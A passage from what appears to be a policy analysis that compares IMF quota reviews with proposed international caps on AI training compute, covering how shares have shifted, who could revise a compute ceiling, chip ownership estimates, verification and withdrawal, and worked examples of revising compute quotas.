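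| Sixth Review | 1976 | 1978 | about 33 | about 5, to oil exporters | No | Oil exporters had money to lend; other members got wider access to loans, and the United States a safer veto |
| Increase for Saudi Arabia | 1981 | 1981 | under 2 | under 2 | No | A large Saudi loan to the IMF |
| Ninth Review | 1990 | 1992 | 50 | 1.4, to Japan | No | Japan's lending; Britain accepted a lower rank |
| Increase for China | 2001 | 2001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No | Hong Kong's return to China |
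| Increases for China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey | 2006 | 2006 | 1.8 | 1.7 | No | Gaps that almost any formula would show; no need for Congress |
| Package of 2008 | 2008 | 2011 | 9.55 | 1.1, to emerging and developing countries | No | Promises made in 2006; six rich members gave up part of their increases |
| Fourteenth Review | 2010 | 2016 | 100 | just over 6, to "dynamic" economies | No | The financial crisis; Congress then delayed it |
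| Fifteenth Review | 2020 | no change | 0 | 0 | No | The United States opposed any increase |
| Sixteenth Review | 2023 | not yet | 50 | 0 | No | No agreement on a formula; Congress has not consented |

The amounts moved are the gains of the countries each decision set out to help, so they are only roughly comparable. In the Fourteenth Review, emerging and developing countries as a whole gained 2.8 points, less than half what the dynamic economies gained. The table leaves out the Seventh and Eleventh Reviews, where the more important dispute was over when the increases would take effect.

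### Growth in total quotas

Total quotas grew every time shares moved, because no member has to accept a smaller quota. For this reason, Wade and Vestergaard's *Why is the IMF at an impasse, and what can be done* (2015) calls the 2010 increase a necessary condition for the shift towards emerging economies.

The size of a quota increase limits how much share can move, but it is a poor guide to how much will. If total quotas grow by a fraction g, the added quotas make up g/(1 + g) of the new total, and no more than that can move. The Ninth and Sixteenth Reviews each raised quotas by 50 percent, which could have moved up to 33 percentage points. The Ninth moved 1.4 points to Japan, and the Sixteenth moved none. The doubling of 2010 could have moved up to 50 points but moved about 6. The increases of 2006 moved 1.7 points out of a possible 1.75, because four countries received all of the added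 quotas.

An increase in total quotas gives members room to change shares, and they decide how much of that room to use. They have used nearly all of it only when the increase was very small.

Which members lose share matters more. The United States' quota share fell by about 1.5 points in the Sixth Review, but no later decision in the table moved it by more than about 0.6 points. Other members, such as Britain, Saudi Arabia and Belgium, bore most of the large losses. A realignment that brought China close to its calculated share would be different, because the United States now exceeds its own calculated share by more than any other member does.

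### The need for a challenger's money

The early cases fit this explanation well. The oil exporters in 1976, Saudi Arabia in 1981 and Japan in 1990 all had money that the IMF wanted, and all gained share. According to the IMF's official history, cited in Hallaert's *The Tragedy of International Organizations in a World Order in Turmoil*, lending and foreign aid gave Japan's government a strong bargaining position. Japanese officials used it by threatening to withhold contributions from the IMF and the World Bank if Japan did not get a larger voice.

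The 2010 reform probably fits too, though less neatly. Kruck and Zangl (2019), in *Trading privileges for support*, describe it as an example of "strategic co-optation", in which established powers give a rising power more say in an institution in return for its support. By their account, China provided financial support to the IMF after the 2008 crisis in exchange for more votes. Such a trade requires a serious challenge to the institution, which the crisis was. It becomes more likely if the rising power is willing and able to help and the two sides can overcome resistance from others who stand to lose.

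Their article is mainly theoretical and uses the IMF as an illustration rather than a test. Two facts complicate the idea of a straightforward exchange of money for quota shares. Members had promised further realignment in 2006, before the crisis. China and others had also provided much of their money by the time the new quotas took effect in 2016, so if there was a bargain, they provided the money about six years before they received the shares.

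The increases of 2001 and 2006 do not fit, because the IMF was not short of money on either occasion.

The IMF relied heavily on Chinese and Japanese loans during the Fifteenth and Sixteenth Reviews, yet neither country gained any share. The IMF's need for a country's money therefore isn't enough to raise that country's share. The country also has to make votes a condition of lending, and China did not. Wade and Vestergaard, who interviewed IMF directors and staff in 2014 and 2015, report that some of the BRICS wanted to threaten to stop lending through the New Arrangements to Borrow, and that China advised against this because it believed waiting would work in its favor.

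The World Bank has gone further than the IMF in linking votes to contributions. In 2016 its members agreed on a formula that weights economic size at 80 percent and contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries at 20 percent (Vestergaard and Wade 2025, *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*). China's contributions to development organisations have since grown quickly, and much of the recent growth went to that fund (Mitchell 2026, *China in the Multilateral Development System*). The formula may have encouraged this, but China was also getting richer and had other reasons to give.

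### The option of going elsewhere

In *Renegotiating the World Order*, the political scientist Phillip Lipscy compares international organisations to firms, which have to keep their customers happy when they have many competitors. Similarly, he argues, unhappy members can force an organisation to change if they have good alternatives, because they can credibly threaten to leave. Without alternatives they have much less leverage, and the countries that wrote the original rules can keep their advantage.

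Lipscy expects votes at the World Bank to follow changes in economic power faster than votes at the IMF. Almost anyone with money can give development aid, including single governments and private donors, so a country unhappy with the World Bank can do much of the same work elsewhere. Crisis lending is harder to split up. Lipscy gives three reasons for concentrating it in one global organisation: the lender has to watch the whole financial system, raise large sums at short notice, and give governments political cover when it imposes unpopular conditions.

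The IMF and the World Bank have the same founders, nearly the same members and similar voting systems, so a difference in how fast they adjust is less likely to come from any of these. In his 2015 article, *Explaining Institutional Change*, Lipscy reports that outcomes at the two "diverged sharply" in the direction he predicted. He adds in his book that Japan, which began pressing both for more votes in the early 1980s, got what it wanted much faster at the World Bank.

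Lipscy also measures how rigid the IMF has been. In *US-Japan Cooperation on the Reform of International Organizations* (2011), he divides each G7 country's voting share by its share of world GDP at nine dates between 1960 and 2004. A ratio of 1 would mean that votes matched economic size. Germany, Italy and Japan, which were absent when the victors designed the IMF, still had too few votes for their economies decades later, while the United States, Britain, France and Canada as a group had too many. These ratios show how long an early advantage can last, but evidence that it lasted because of a lack of alternatives has to come from the comparison with the World Bank.

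Lipscy describes the internal rules of the two organisations as identical, but they differ on issuing new shares, which matters most here. The World Bank needs 75 percent of the votes to issue new shares, so the United States cannot block an issue alone. However, every member of the Bank has a right to buy enough of any new shares to keep its percentage, which IMF members do not have. The comparison is weaker as a result, because faster change at the Bank could come from the lower threshold rather than from competition.

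The other difficulty is that, according to Vestergaard and Wade, shareholdings at the World Bank closely followed IMF quotas for many years. The two had clearly diverged by 2008, when Japan had 7.84 percent of the votes at the Bank but only 6.00 percent at the IMF.

Later events test the theory a second time, now with China as the main challenger. The Bank's figures come from Vestergaard and Wade. The first IMF column includes the 2006 increases.

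| Member | World Bank before 2008 | World Bank after 2018 | Change | IMF before the 2008 package | IMF now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.34 | 15.87 | −0.47 | 16.73 | 16.49 | −0.24 |
| Japan | 7.84 | 6.83 | −1.01 | 6.00 | 6.14 | +0.14 |
| China | 2.78 | 5.71 | +2.93 | 3.65 | 6.08 | +2.43 |
| India | 2.78 | 2.93 | +0.15 | 1.88 | 2.63 | +0.75 |
| Brazil | 2.07 | 2.25 | +0.18 | 1.38 | 2.22 | +0.84 |

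(All figures are percentages of votes, and the changes are in percentage points.)

The results are mixed. The World Bank cut Japan's share by a full percentage point as the country's weight in the world economy declined, while the IMF raised Japan's share slightly. This supports Lipscy's argument, as does the Bank's 2018 decision to give China another 1.26 points while the IMF was not changing any shares.

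India and Brazil gained far more at the IMF than at the World Bank, partly because they started lower at the IMF. China gained about half a percentage point more at the Bank, but counting the IMF's 2006 increases removes that difference, and China's share of the votes is still slightly smaller at the Bank. China had helped found two rival development banks by then, but its share shows little sign that this competition made the World Bank much more responsive.

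Lipscy's theory also has trouble explaining differences between the IMF's own decisions. Alternatives to the IMF change slowly, so they cannot explain why members moved 6 points of quota share in 2010 and none in 2023. If anything, the alternatives had grown, so the theory would predict a more flexible IMF. By 2023 the IMF's lending capacity of about $1 trillion was less than 30 percent of the world's crisis funds, according to *The International Monetary Fund and Quota Reform* (Merling and Kring, 2023). Currency swaps between central banks supplied about $1.5 trillion and regional funds another $1 trillion.

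These sums may overstate what a country in trouble can use. Central banks choose their swap partners. Asian governments set up a regional fund, the Chiang Mai Initiative, after the crisis of the late 1990s because many felt that the IMF had treated them harshly, but the fund had barely functioned by 2015. When South Korea needed dollars in 2008, it went to the US central bank, and Indonesia went to Japan's in 2009. The IMF is still hard to replace for most countries.

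China, by contrast, is unlikely to need an IMF loan and can lend through other channels instead. Doing so could hurt the IMF over time, but it gives China less leverage in any single review than threatening to withdraw money the IMF needs immediately would.

Lipscy's theory is therefore more useful for explaining why the IMF changes slowly in general than for explaining when it changes.

### Ratification at home

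Ratification mostly explains when changes took effect, including much of the gap in the table between the year of agreement and the year in force. The 2001 and 2006 increases took effect in the year the Governors approved them, whereas the Fourteenth Review, which needed approval from the US Congress, took more than five years.

Congress was not responsible for every delay. It accepted the 2008 package well before enough other members had ratified the amendment on basic votes.

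Ratification explains much less about how far shares moved. In the Fifteenth Review, the US Treasury opposed an increase before Congress had anything to consider. In the Sixteenth, members could not agree on how to change shares.

Governments may also use legislatures as an excuse. Wade and Vestergaard suggested in 2015 that the Obama administration was hiding behind Congress because it feared that the 2010 reform would lead to larger changes later. That suspicion looks weaker now, since the administration accepted several conditions from Congress to get the reform through that December. They also suspected that other G7 governments were hiding behind the United States. This is harder to dismiss, because European governments could support reform at little risk to themselves as long as another country was holding it up.

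Challenger countries can also lose votes because of their own legislatures. In 2010, World Bank members agreed to raise the combined voting power of developing and transition countries to 47.19 percent. By the 2018 talks it was only 46.9 percent, largely because some of these countries had not taken up their new shares, often for lack of parliamentary approval.

No single explanation covers all nine decisions. Growth made the changes possible, and a challenger's money helped most when the challenger was willing to withhold it. Incumbents could take their time because the alternatives were weak. How long the winners then waited for their new shares depended on ratification.

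### Gridlock or gradual adjustment?

Wade and Vestergaard argue that its veto gives the United States the leading position at the IMF, but that divisions in Washington make it use that position more to block than to lead. As a result, they argue, the IMF is badly stuck, depends on short-term loans from its members, and gradually loses authority as countries make other arrangements.

Others share the worry about legitimacy. The Bretton Woods Project's *Clock is ticking* (2023) points out that governments have made much the same promises on quotas for at least 15 years. Emerging and developing countries produce about 60 percent of world output but have about 40 percent of the votes, according to Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques. Chatham House's *The IMF must keep pace with a changing world economy* (2025) warns that if China loses interest in the IMF, countries may build up larger reserves,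 which is an expensive way to prepare for a crisis.

The case for gradual adjustment rests on the United States still being an IMF member and the largest contributor, which was not inevitable. In 1984 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, where it paid the largest share of the budget but had one vote like everyone else, and it stayed away for nearly twenty years. The Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump administration called for the United States to leave both the IMF and the World Bank. A government that values American money and participation can reasonably prefer a slow reform to one that might drive the United States out.

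Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that legal safeguards in founding treaties help countries keep cooperating while power shifts, because they balance the interests of strong and weak states. The veto protects the United States, but the rule that nobody can cut a member's quota without its consent also protects weaker members such as Ethiopia. The Atlantic Council accepts that China and other emerging economies have too few votes. It recommends correcting this if the political climate becomes more cooperative again, and until then giving poorer countries more influence in other ways, such as on the boards and in the choice of managers.

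Andreas Kruck and Bernhard Zangl fall between these positions. In *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts* (2020), they count a reform as adaptation if the two sides agree on it, it at least partly meets the challenger's demands, and it narrows the gap between power and rules. The 2010 reform easily meets these criteria. They also consider gains that quota shares don't show. They write that in 2012 China threatened to withdraw from the IMF's efforts to contain the financial crisis, and used this threat to win American agreement to more even-handed monitoring of members' economies.

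#### What they disagree about in fact

Part of the disagreement comes from the period each side has in mind. The side that sees adaptation judges each reform by what it changed, and the 2010 reform closed more than half of the gaps that existed at the time. The other side sees failure because it compares 2006 with today, and China's gap is much wider now than it was then.

Japan's experience counts against the gradual reading. Hallaert found that Japan's quota shortfall was larger by the Eleventh Review than before the Ninth. The shortfall eventually disappeared because Japan's economy shrank relative to the rest of the world, not because its quota caught up. If China's gap closes the same way, it will be hard to call that reform.

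The two sides also make different guesses about what the United States would do if it lost its IMF veto. It might leave, lend less or just complain. Nobody knows, because this has never happened. Its withdrawals from UNESCO are a poor guide, since it loses far less by leaving a cultural agency than it would by giving up its influence over lending to countries in crisis.

The loss of legitimacy is just as hard to measure. Some of what Wade and Vestergaard feared in 2015 has not happened. Lenders, including China, kept renewing their loans to the IMF, and China even consented to a quota increase that did not raise its share. Countries may still resent the IMF while using it, but if low legitimacy had large practical effects, we would expect to have seen more of them by now.

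#### What they disagree about in values

Even if the two sides agreed on all these facts, they would disagree about what a fair share is. Many critics think votes should follow economic size. Some governments that lend more than they borrow think votes should go mainly to those who provide the money. One executive director from a rich country, speaking about the World Bank, asked Vestergaard and Wade, "Since when do the customers control a bank?"

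The Bank's members adopted "equitable voting power" as a goal, but they have a similar dispute over what it means. Many middle-income countries think each country's votes should match the size of its economy. Rich countries tend to read the goal as moving developing countries as a group towards half of the votes, which would let rich countries keep a majority.

Some critics want votes to follow GDP. A more radical view is that they should follow population. In *The Global Democratic Deficit*, Druschke and Nievas (2026) calculate that a citizen of a rich country has about 14 times as much voting power at the IMF as a citizen of a poorer one. They also find that a given share of the votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as it costs the richest.

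Countries may also differ in how much unfairness they should accept to keep the largest contributor in the IMF. A country that may soon need a rescue loan could sensibly put the IMF's funding first. China is less likely to need one, so it has more reason to put its share first, although in practice it has been patient.

The evidence since 2010 favors the critics on shares. Two reviews in a row have left shares unchanged, and the third has produced principles but no numbers. The defenders have a better case on the IMF's finances, which have held up well through the deadlock. It is still unclear whether the slow pace was necessary to keep the United States in the IMF.

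### How far the record can be trusted

Nine decisions are very few for testing four explanations, especially when several causes often occurred together. In 2010 total quotas doubled, a crisis made emerging economies' money more valuable, and the United States put pressure on Europe. We cannot tell from the record which of these mattered most, or whether the reform would have happened without any one of them.

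The challengers also differed in ways the table does not show. Japan was an American ally when it gained share in 1990, and China is a rival. Hallaert argues that the United States blocked the Fifteenth Review largely to keep China from gaining influence. He also points out that American anger over trade with Japan in the 1980s was much like today's anger over trade with China, so economic rivalry alone did not prevent a deal. The alliance may explain why Japan succeeded, but so may the fact that its gain came mostly from Britain's share, while China's would come partly from America's. With only one case of each, we cannot separate these two explanations.

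Any proposal that threatened the American veto needed American votes to pass, so governments had little reason to put one forward. The nine answers of "no" in the column on blocking power are therefore weak evidence that shares can move only when the veto is safe. The table includes only decisions that reached an outcome under the veto. It cannot show what members would have agreed to without one, because at least one member has always been able to block a change in quotas on its own.

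The World Bank is the closest comparison, since the United States cannot block a new issue of shares there by itself. In 2018 its members gave China a meaningfully larger share and let no country lose more than 5 percent of its existing share. They reviewed the shares again in 2020 and changed nothing. Directors with more than half of the votes wanted to end that review without an adjustment, those with just over 20 percent wanted to keep working on one, and the rest took no position.

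Removing one country's veto may do less than critics of the IMF hope, because a large group of members who are content with their shares can block a change just as well. The World Bank's record does not isolate the effect of a veto, because its members can also protect their percentages by buying new shares. A compute agreement without a veto for its largest holder would presumably face similar resistance from every state that expected to lose share.

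## What a compute cap would divide, and how it differs from an IMF quota

Most published proposals for a compute cap would limit how much compute a developer may use to train one AI system. The limit would be the same in every country, so there would be nothing to divide among states. IMF quota reviews are therefore a direct precedent only for an agreement that gives each state a share of a limited total, and hardly anyone has drafted one. For the other proposals, the IMF record is relevant mainly to who may change the limit.

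### One ceiling for every country

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty under which states would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion steps, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, chose the same ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They deliberately set it a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

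*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would combine hardware locks, chip registers and sales rules to prevent training runs above roughly 10^25 FLOP. Christoph's World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests tradable permits instead.

| Proposal | What it limits | National shares? | Who may change the limit |
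|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Each AI system, at 10^24 FLOP | No | States at yearly meetings, later a new agency |
| Scher and colleagues | Each training run, at 10^24 FLOP | No | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Each training run, at about 10^25 FLOP, and chip production | None for training | Regulators, with an expert panel |
| Christoph | Total compute for high-stakes training runs in a given period | No, permits go to developers | A regulator |

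A ceiling on each training run limits the size of a model but not the size of a country's AI industry. A country with a million AI chips would face the same ceiling as one with ten thousand, but it could carry out a hundred times as many permitted runs at once or serve a hundred times as many users.

The proposals differ mostly in how high they set the ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four of them name a ceiling, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. They report that by 2025 Miotti and several co-authors had raised the prohibited level to 10^27 FLOP in a plan called *A Narrow Path*.

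### Who could change the ceiling

Under Miotti's treaty, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, but the treaty has no voting rule for changing it. States would later negotiate the creation of an agency to take over the adjustments. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), also recommends yearly talks. Its "national compute cap" is a limit that each country would adopt at home, starting with the United States and Britain, rather than a share of a world total.

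The MIRI draft has much more detailed rules. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would propose changes to the ceilings, and either country could veto those changes. Amendments to the agreement itself would take effect once the Council agreed on them. Other states could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years but would have no vote.

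The United States and China would each have half of the voting power on the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome, and everyone else would have none. Power would be more concentrated than at the IMF, where the United States can block a quota change by itself but needs members with another 68.5 percent of the votes to pass one. Admitting more states would make the Council more representative, but each new member would also have a veto, which would make any change harder to pass.

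Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the head of the technical body could change a ceiling immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. Suppose that researchers found a much more efficient way to train models, and the technical body cut the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in response. If either country then withheld its approval, the ceiling would go back to 10^24, even though the discovery had made runs of that size more dangerous. Scher and colleagues defend consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the limits, but it also lets either country keep an outdated limit in place.

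Either country could also veto individual projects. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so a laboratory in Brazil could not start a medium-sized run if either refused. The United States has no comparable power over ordinary IMF loans, which need only a simple majority of the Executive Board.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise the ceiling quickly, as the European Commission can change the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. They suggest adjusting it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. If regulators applied such a test mechanically, the ceiling would change more or less automatically, as only basic votes do at the IMF. But they have not settled which tests to use, and think current ones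 are too imprecise to rely on without a large safety margin.

### Proposals that would limit a total

Christoph's scheme is the closest to the IMF's arithmetic because it has a total. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes, cap the compute available for them in each period, and issue permits that developers could trade. Safer developers would need fewer permits. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, for instance, a company with a good safety evaluation might need permits for only 0.8 × 10^26, and one with a poor evaluation might need 1.5 × 10^26. (These multipliers are hypothetical.)

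States would hold no shares in this scheme, but trading would still produce national shares, depending on where the buyers were. The companies with the most money could buy the most permits, and they are probably in countries that already have most of the compute. Christoph would use auction revenue to build up auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them, which would compensate poorer countries with money and expertise rather than compute. He does not explain which body would act as the regulator or how countries would vote in it.

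His model is the European Union's carbon market. Regulators issued too many permits at first and prices crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent. This is an encouraging precedent for starting with a loose limit, provided the regulator can tighten it over the objections of the largest holders.

Limits on chip production could also lead to national shares, because someone would have to decide who received the fixed number of AI chips made each year. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both the pause button and the MIRI draft include such limits. The MIRI draft mostly leaves allocation to buyers and sellers, since chip sales among the parties would normally be approved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would make chip imports depend on whether a country had a certified system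 of AI regulation. Each country would either qualify or not, so no one would need to work out its share.

### Limits on capability instead of compute

OpenAI's leaders recently proposed limiting what AI can do rather than how much compute goes into it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 23 November 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted a shared limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as guessing among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction.

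A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on these limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase.

Choosing a measure involves a trade-off between accuracy and ease of checking. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes the same trade-off for any condition that would let states relax a limit. Such a condition should track the real risk, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met, but the conditions that are easiest to check are often the least accurate. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is easy to calculate but may be a poor guide to risk. A model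 can also gain abilities through reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from rewards, without getting better at predicting text. A company close to a perplexity limit might therefore rely more on that kind of training.

IMF members have had similar arguments over whether to measure GDP at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity. But a common limit on capability would leave no shares to divide, because every company would face the same limit. The leading company would reach it first and so would have the most to gain from raising it.

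### Who holds the world's AI chips

If states did divide a total, they would probably start from what each already had, and nobody knows this precisely. The research group Epoch AI has tried to trace the owners of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report its results:

| Owner | Chips (millions) | Share of total (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI could identify as owners | 15.7 | 78 |
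| Owners in China | 1.12 | 5.5 |
| Other owners, including unknown ones | 3.36 | 17 |

They give no total for the United States. The best-known large buyers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, are American, so most of the 15.7 million chips probably belong to American companies.

The margin of error is large compared with China's share. Koopmanschap and Barten think that around a million chips could remain unaccounted for even after more tracing, almost as many as Epoch AI attributes to China. They also note that one estimate of the number of large data centres probably missed Chinese facilities. Epoch AI knows even less about where the chips are, and has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the sites of only about 15 percent of them.

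By these rough figures, if votes followed chip ownership and a change needed 85 percent of the vote, a state would need just over 3 million chips to block it alone. The United States would have that many if only a fifth of the 15.7 million chips were American-owned. China would not, unless it also owned more than half of the 3.36 million chips in the last row.

The United States could have far more power than it has at the IMF. If nearly two-thirds of the 15.7 million chips were American, it would hold a majority of the votes and could pass any change that required a simple majority. Under an 85 percent rule, it would still need votes from other states, which together could block it.

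China's 5.5 percent would be close to its 6.08 percent of votes at the IMF, where it is by far the most underrepresented member. China would have little reason to join an agreement on those terms. This may be why Scher and colleagues ignored chip counts and gave China the same veto as the United States. They expect no agreement to work without both countries.

The results would also depend on whether negotiators counted chips by owner, location or user. An American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to customers in Japan, and any of the three countries could claim the chips. If present holdings determined future shares, governments would have a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the count.

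### What a larger share would bring

A member that receives a larger IMF quota pays more money into the Fund, gains votes and can borrow more. A larger compute quota would let a state use more chips without paying anything into a common fund. Compute shares would probably be harder to revise than IMF shares as a result. Oil exporters and Japan gained IMF share when other members wanted their money, but a state asking for a larger share of capped compute would not automatically bring the others anything in return.

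A few states could offer something else. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. South Korea has two of the three companies that make the fast memory AI chips require. An agreement would be very difficult to enforce without these governments, so they could ask for larger quotas in exchange for their help. (Taiwan might have to do so indirectly. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement without joining, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.)

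Compute shares could also be easier to revise than IMF quotas. If states could trade compute quotas, a large holder might accept payment for a smaller share, whereas IMF members cannot sell their quotas. States could also keep votes separate from compute, as the MIRI draft does. A poor country could then get more compute without reducing anyone's voting share, whereas increasing one country's IMF quota reduces other members' voting shares.

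### A total that might shrink

The IMF has changed its members' shares only by increasing total quotas, but a compute cap might not grow at all. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year as training methods improve. At that rate, a developer four years from now could match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today using about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so a ceiling meant to hold capability constant would have to fall by a factor of about 80. Miotti expects to lower his ceiling over time for this reason. The MIRI draft would also restrict AI research, partly to slow these improvements.

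A falling compute cap would reverse the incentive to consent. An IMF member that refuses a quota increase loses share if the others accept theirs, whereas a state that refused a compute cut would gain share if the others accepted theirs. Suppose three states held 50, 30 and 20 units of compute and wanted to reduce the total from 100 to 80. Equal cuts of a fifth would leave them with 40, 24 and 16 units, and their shares would not change. If the largest refused and the other two still met the target by cutting to 30 units between them, its share would rise from 50 to 62.5 percent.

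If the total falls by a fraction d and a state with share s refuses any cut, its share rises to s / (1 − d), provided the other states take larger cuts to compensate, which they would have little reason to do. If every state could refuse a smaller allocation, as IMF members can refuse a smaller quota, the cap would probably not fall at all. This difference from IMF quotas makes revision much harder, and it matters most when new discoveries make a lower cap urgent.

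Shares would be easier to revise if the cap were temporary and started low. Finke expects states to relax a limit in gradual steps. If the limit were a total divided among states, they could give most of each increase to those with small shares, and nobody would have to switch off any chips. Revising shares would then be about as hard as it is at the IMF.

### Chips that belong to companies

IMF quotas belong to governments, so no Belgian company had to close anything when Belgium lost almost a third of its quota share in the 2010 reform. Most compute is privately owned, and a cut to a country's compute quota could force companies to idle chips they had paid for.

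Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips in data centres under international monitoring, and move small clusters into larger sites that the owners could use remotely. But monitoring would burden owners much less than a cut would. If the US government seized the chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners. Belfield expects international rules for the most advanced AI to concern only five to ten companies. Having so few should make enforcement easier, but each would have a lot to lose from a revision and be rich enough to lobby against it. Private ownership would probably make shares of compute harder to revise than IMF quotas, since the US Congress took five years to approve an IMF reform that cost no American company anything.

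Companies can also use compute in other countries, whereas governments cannot draw on other countries' IMF quotas. If the United States had used up its compute quota and Brazil had not, an American company could rent a Brazilian data centre. National shares would then matter less to companies, which might resist a revision less. Brazil's share would also matter less to Brazil, because the compute on its territory would mainly serve someone else.

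### How fast compute can move

China's calculated quota share at the IMF took well over a decade to rise from 6.4 to 14.6 percent. Shares of compute can change much faster. The fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt AI data centre takes 12 months, according to Finke, and one company completed a large AI facility in about four months.

A gigawatt is enough power for about a million chips like Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. If the chips in Epoch AI's count are roughly comparable, one gigawatt site would raise China's share from 5.5 to about 10 percent. Three would raise it to almost 18 percent, enough to block a change under an 85 percent rule. This assumes that China could get the chips and that nobody else built anything in the meantime, which is unlikely, but it shows how quickly an agreed distribution could become outdated. An IMF-style review every five years or a ratification process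 like that of the 2010 reform would be far too slow.

An effective cap would stop this movement, but it would also make it harder to measure how outdated the shares had become. China's economy could outgrow its IMF quota, and its GDP showed how large the gap was. A state that kept to its compute quota could not outgrow it, so its case for a larger share would have to rest on what it might have built. Negotiators would have to estimate that from indirect measures such as its GDP, electricity supply or chip industry, and each government would probably favour the measures that suited it. On balance, how quickly compute changes makes revision harder, because states would need to review shares more often and would agree less on how to measure what had changed.

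### Hiding chips or leaving

A state unhappy with its compute quota could build data centres in secret, whereas if a dissatisfied IMF member lends its money elsewhere, the other members will usually know. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 or more H100-class chips, mainly by their cooling equipment, as long as nobody tries to hide them. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a state tries to hide its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

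That would be enough for a serious violation. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 chips would take a little over a day.

A state could also leave openly. It would have to give six months' notice under Miotti's treaty and twelve under the MIRI draft. Finke recommends only four months, so that the parties could still respond if an outsider began to catch up. A departure would do more damage than one from the IMF, which could keep lending with fewer members. A compute cap is meant to stop dangerous development everywhere, so it could fail if a single major power left.

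Lipscy argues that members with good alternatives can force an international organisation to adapt. If so, the threat of leaving should make shares easier to revise, at least for states that could build advanced AI alone. But the United States, as the largest holder, would have the best alternative. It could threaten to leave if its share fell as credibly as China could if its own share didn't rise. Finke puts the American lead over China at only about seven months, so neither could safely ignore the other's threat. The two might therefore revise shares between themselves more readily than IMF members do, though either could still refuse a change that helped only the other.

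Smaller states would gain much less leverage. Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdrew would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. The remaining parties could respond to dangerous AI work with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. The United States and China have the means to use these measures against a country like Brazil, which could not use them in return.

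## Rules for revising compute quotas, tested against the IMF record

Suppose an agreement caps AI compute at 100 units, where a unit could be any fixed number of chips. State A holds 60 units, state B holds 20, and four small states hold 5 each. Each unit carries one vote. As at the IMF, a change in quotas needs 85 percent of the votes, and each state must consent to any change in its own quota. The states agree on a measure of need or capacity, perhaps one that combines GDP and electricity supply. This measure matched the quotas when the states signed, but it now gives A 45 percent, B 35 percent and the four small states 20 percent in total.

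A and B can each block a change alone. The four small states can block one only if they all vote against it, since A, B and one small state together have exactly 85 percent.

### What the IMF's rules would allow

| Cap | How the states distribute it | Units of A, B and the small states | Shares (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nobody accepts a cut | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 20 |
| 100 | A gives B 15 units | 45, 35, 20 | 45, 35, 20 |
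| 150 | Equal percentage increase | 90, 30, 30 | 60, 20, 20 |
| 150 | New units follow the measure | 82.5, 37.5, 30 | 55, 25, 20 |
| 150 | New units bring every share to the measure | 67.5, 52.5, 30 | 45, 35, 20 |
| 150 | All new units go to B | 60, 70, 20 | 40, 46.7, 13.3 |
| 80 | Equal percentage cut | 48, 16, 16 | 60, 20, 20 |
| 80 | A refuses a cut and the others halve their quotas | 60, 10, 10 | 75, 12.5, 12.5 |
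| 80 | A takes the whole cut | 40, 20, 20 | 50, 25, 25 |
| 80 | All quotas follow the measure | 36, 28, 16 | 45, 35, 20 |

If the cap stays at 100, B can gain only what another state gives up. For the shares to match the measure, A would have to give up a quarter of its quota, and it could block the change by voting against it or withholding consent. Unless B has something to offer in return, the shares stay as they are.

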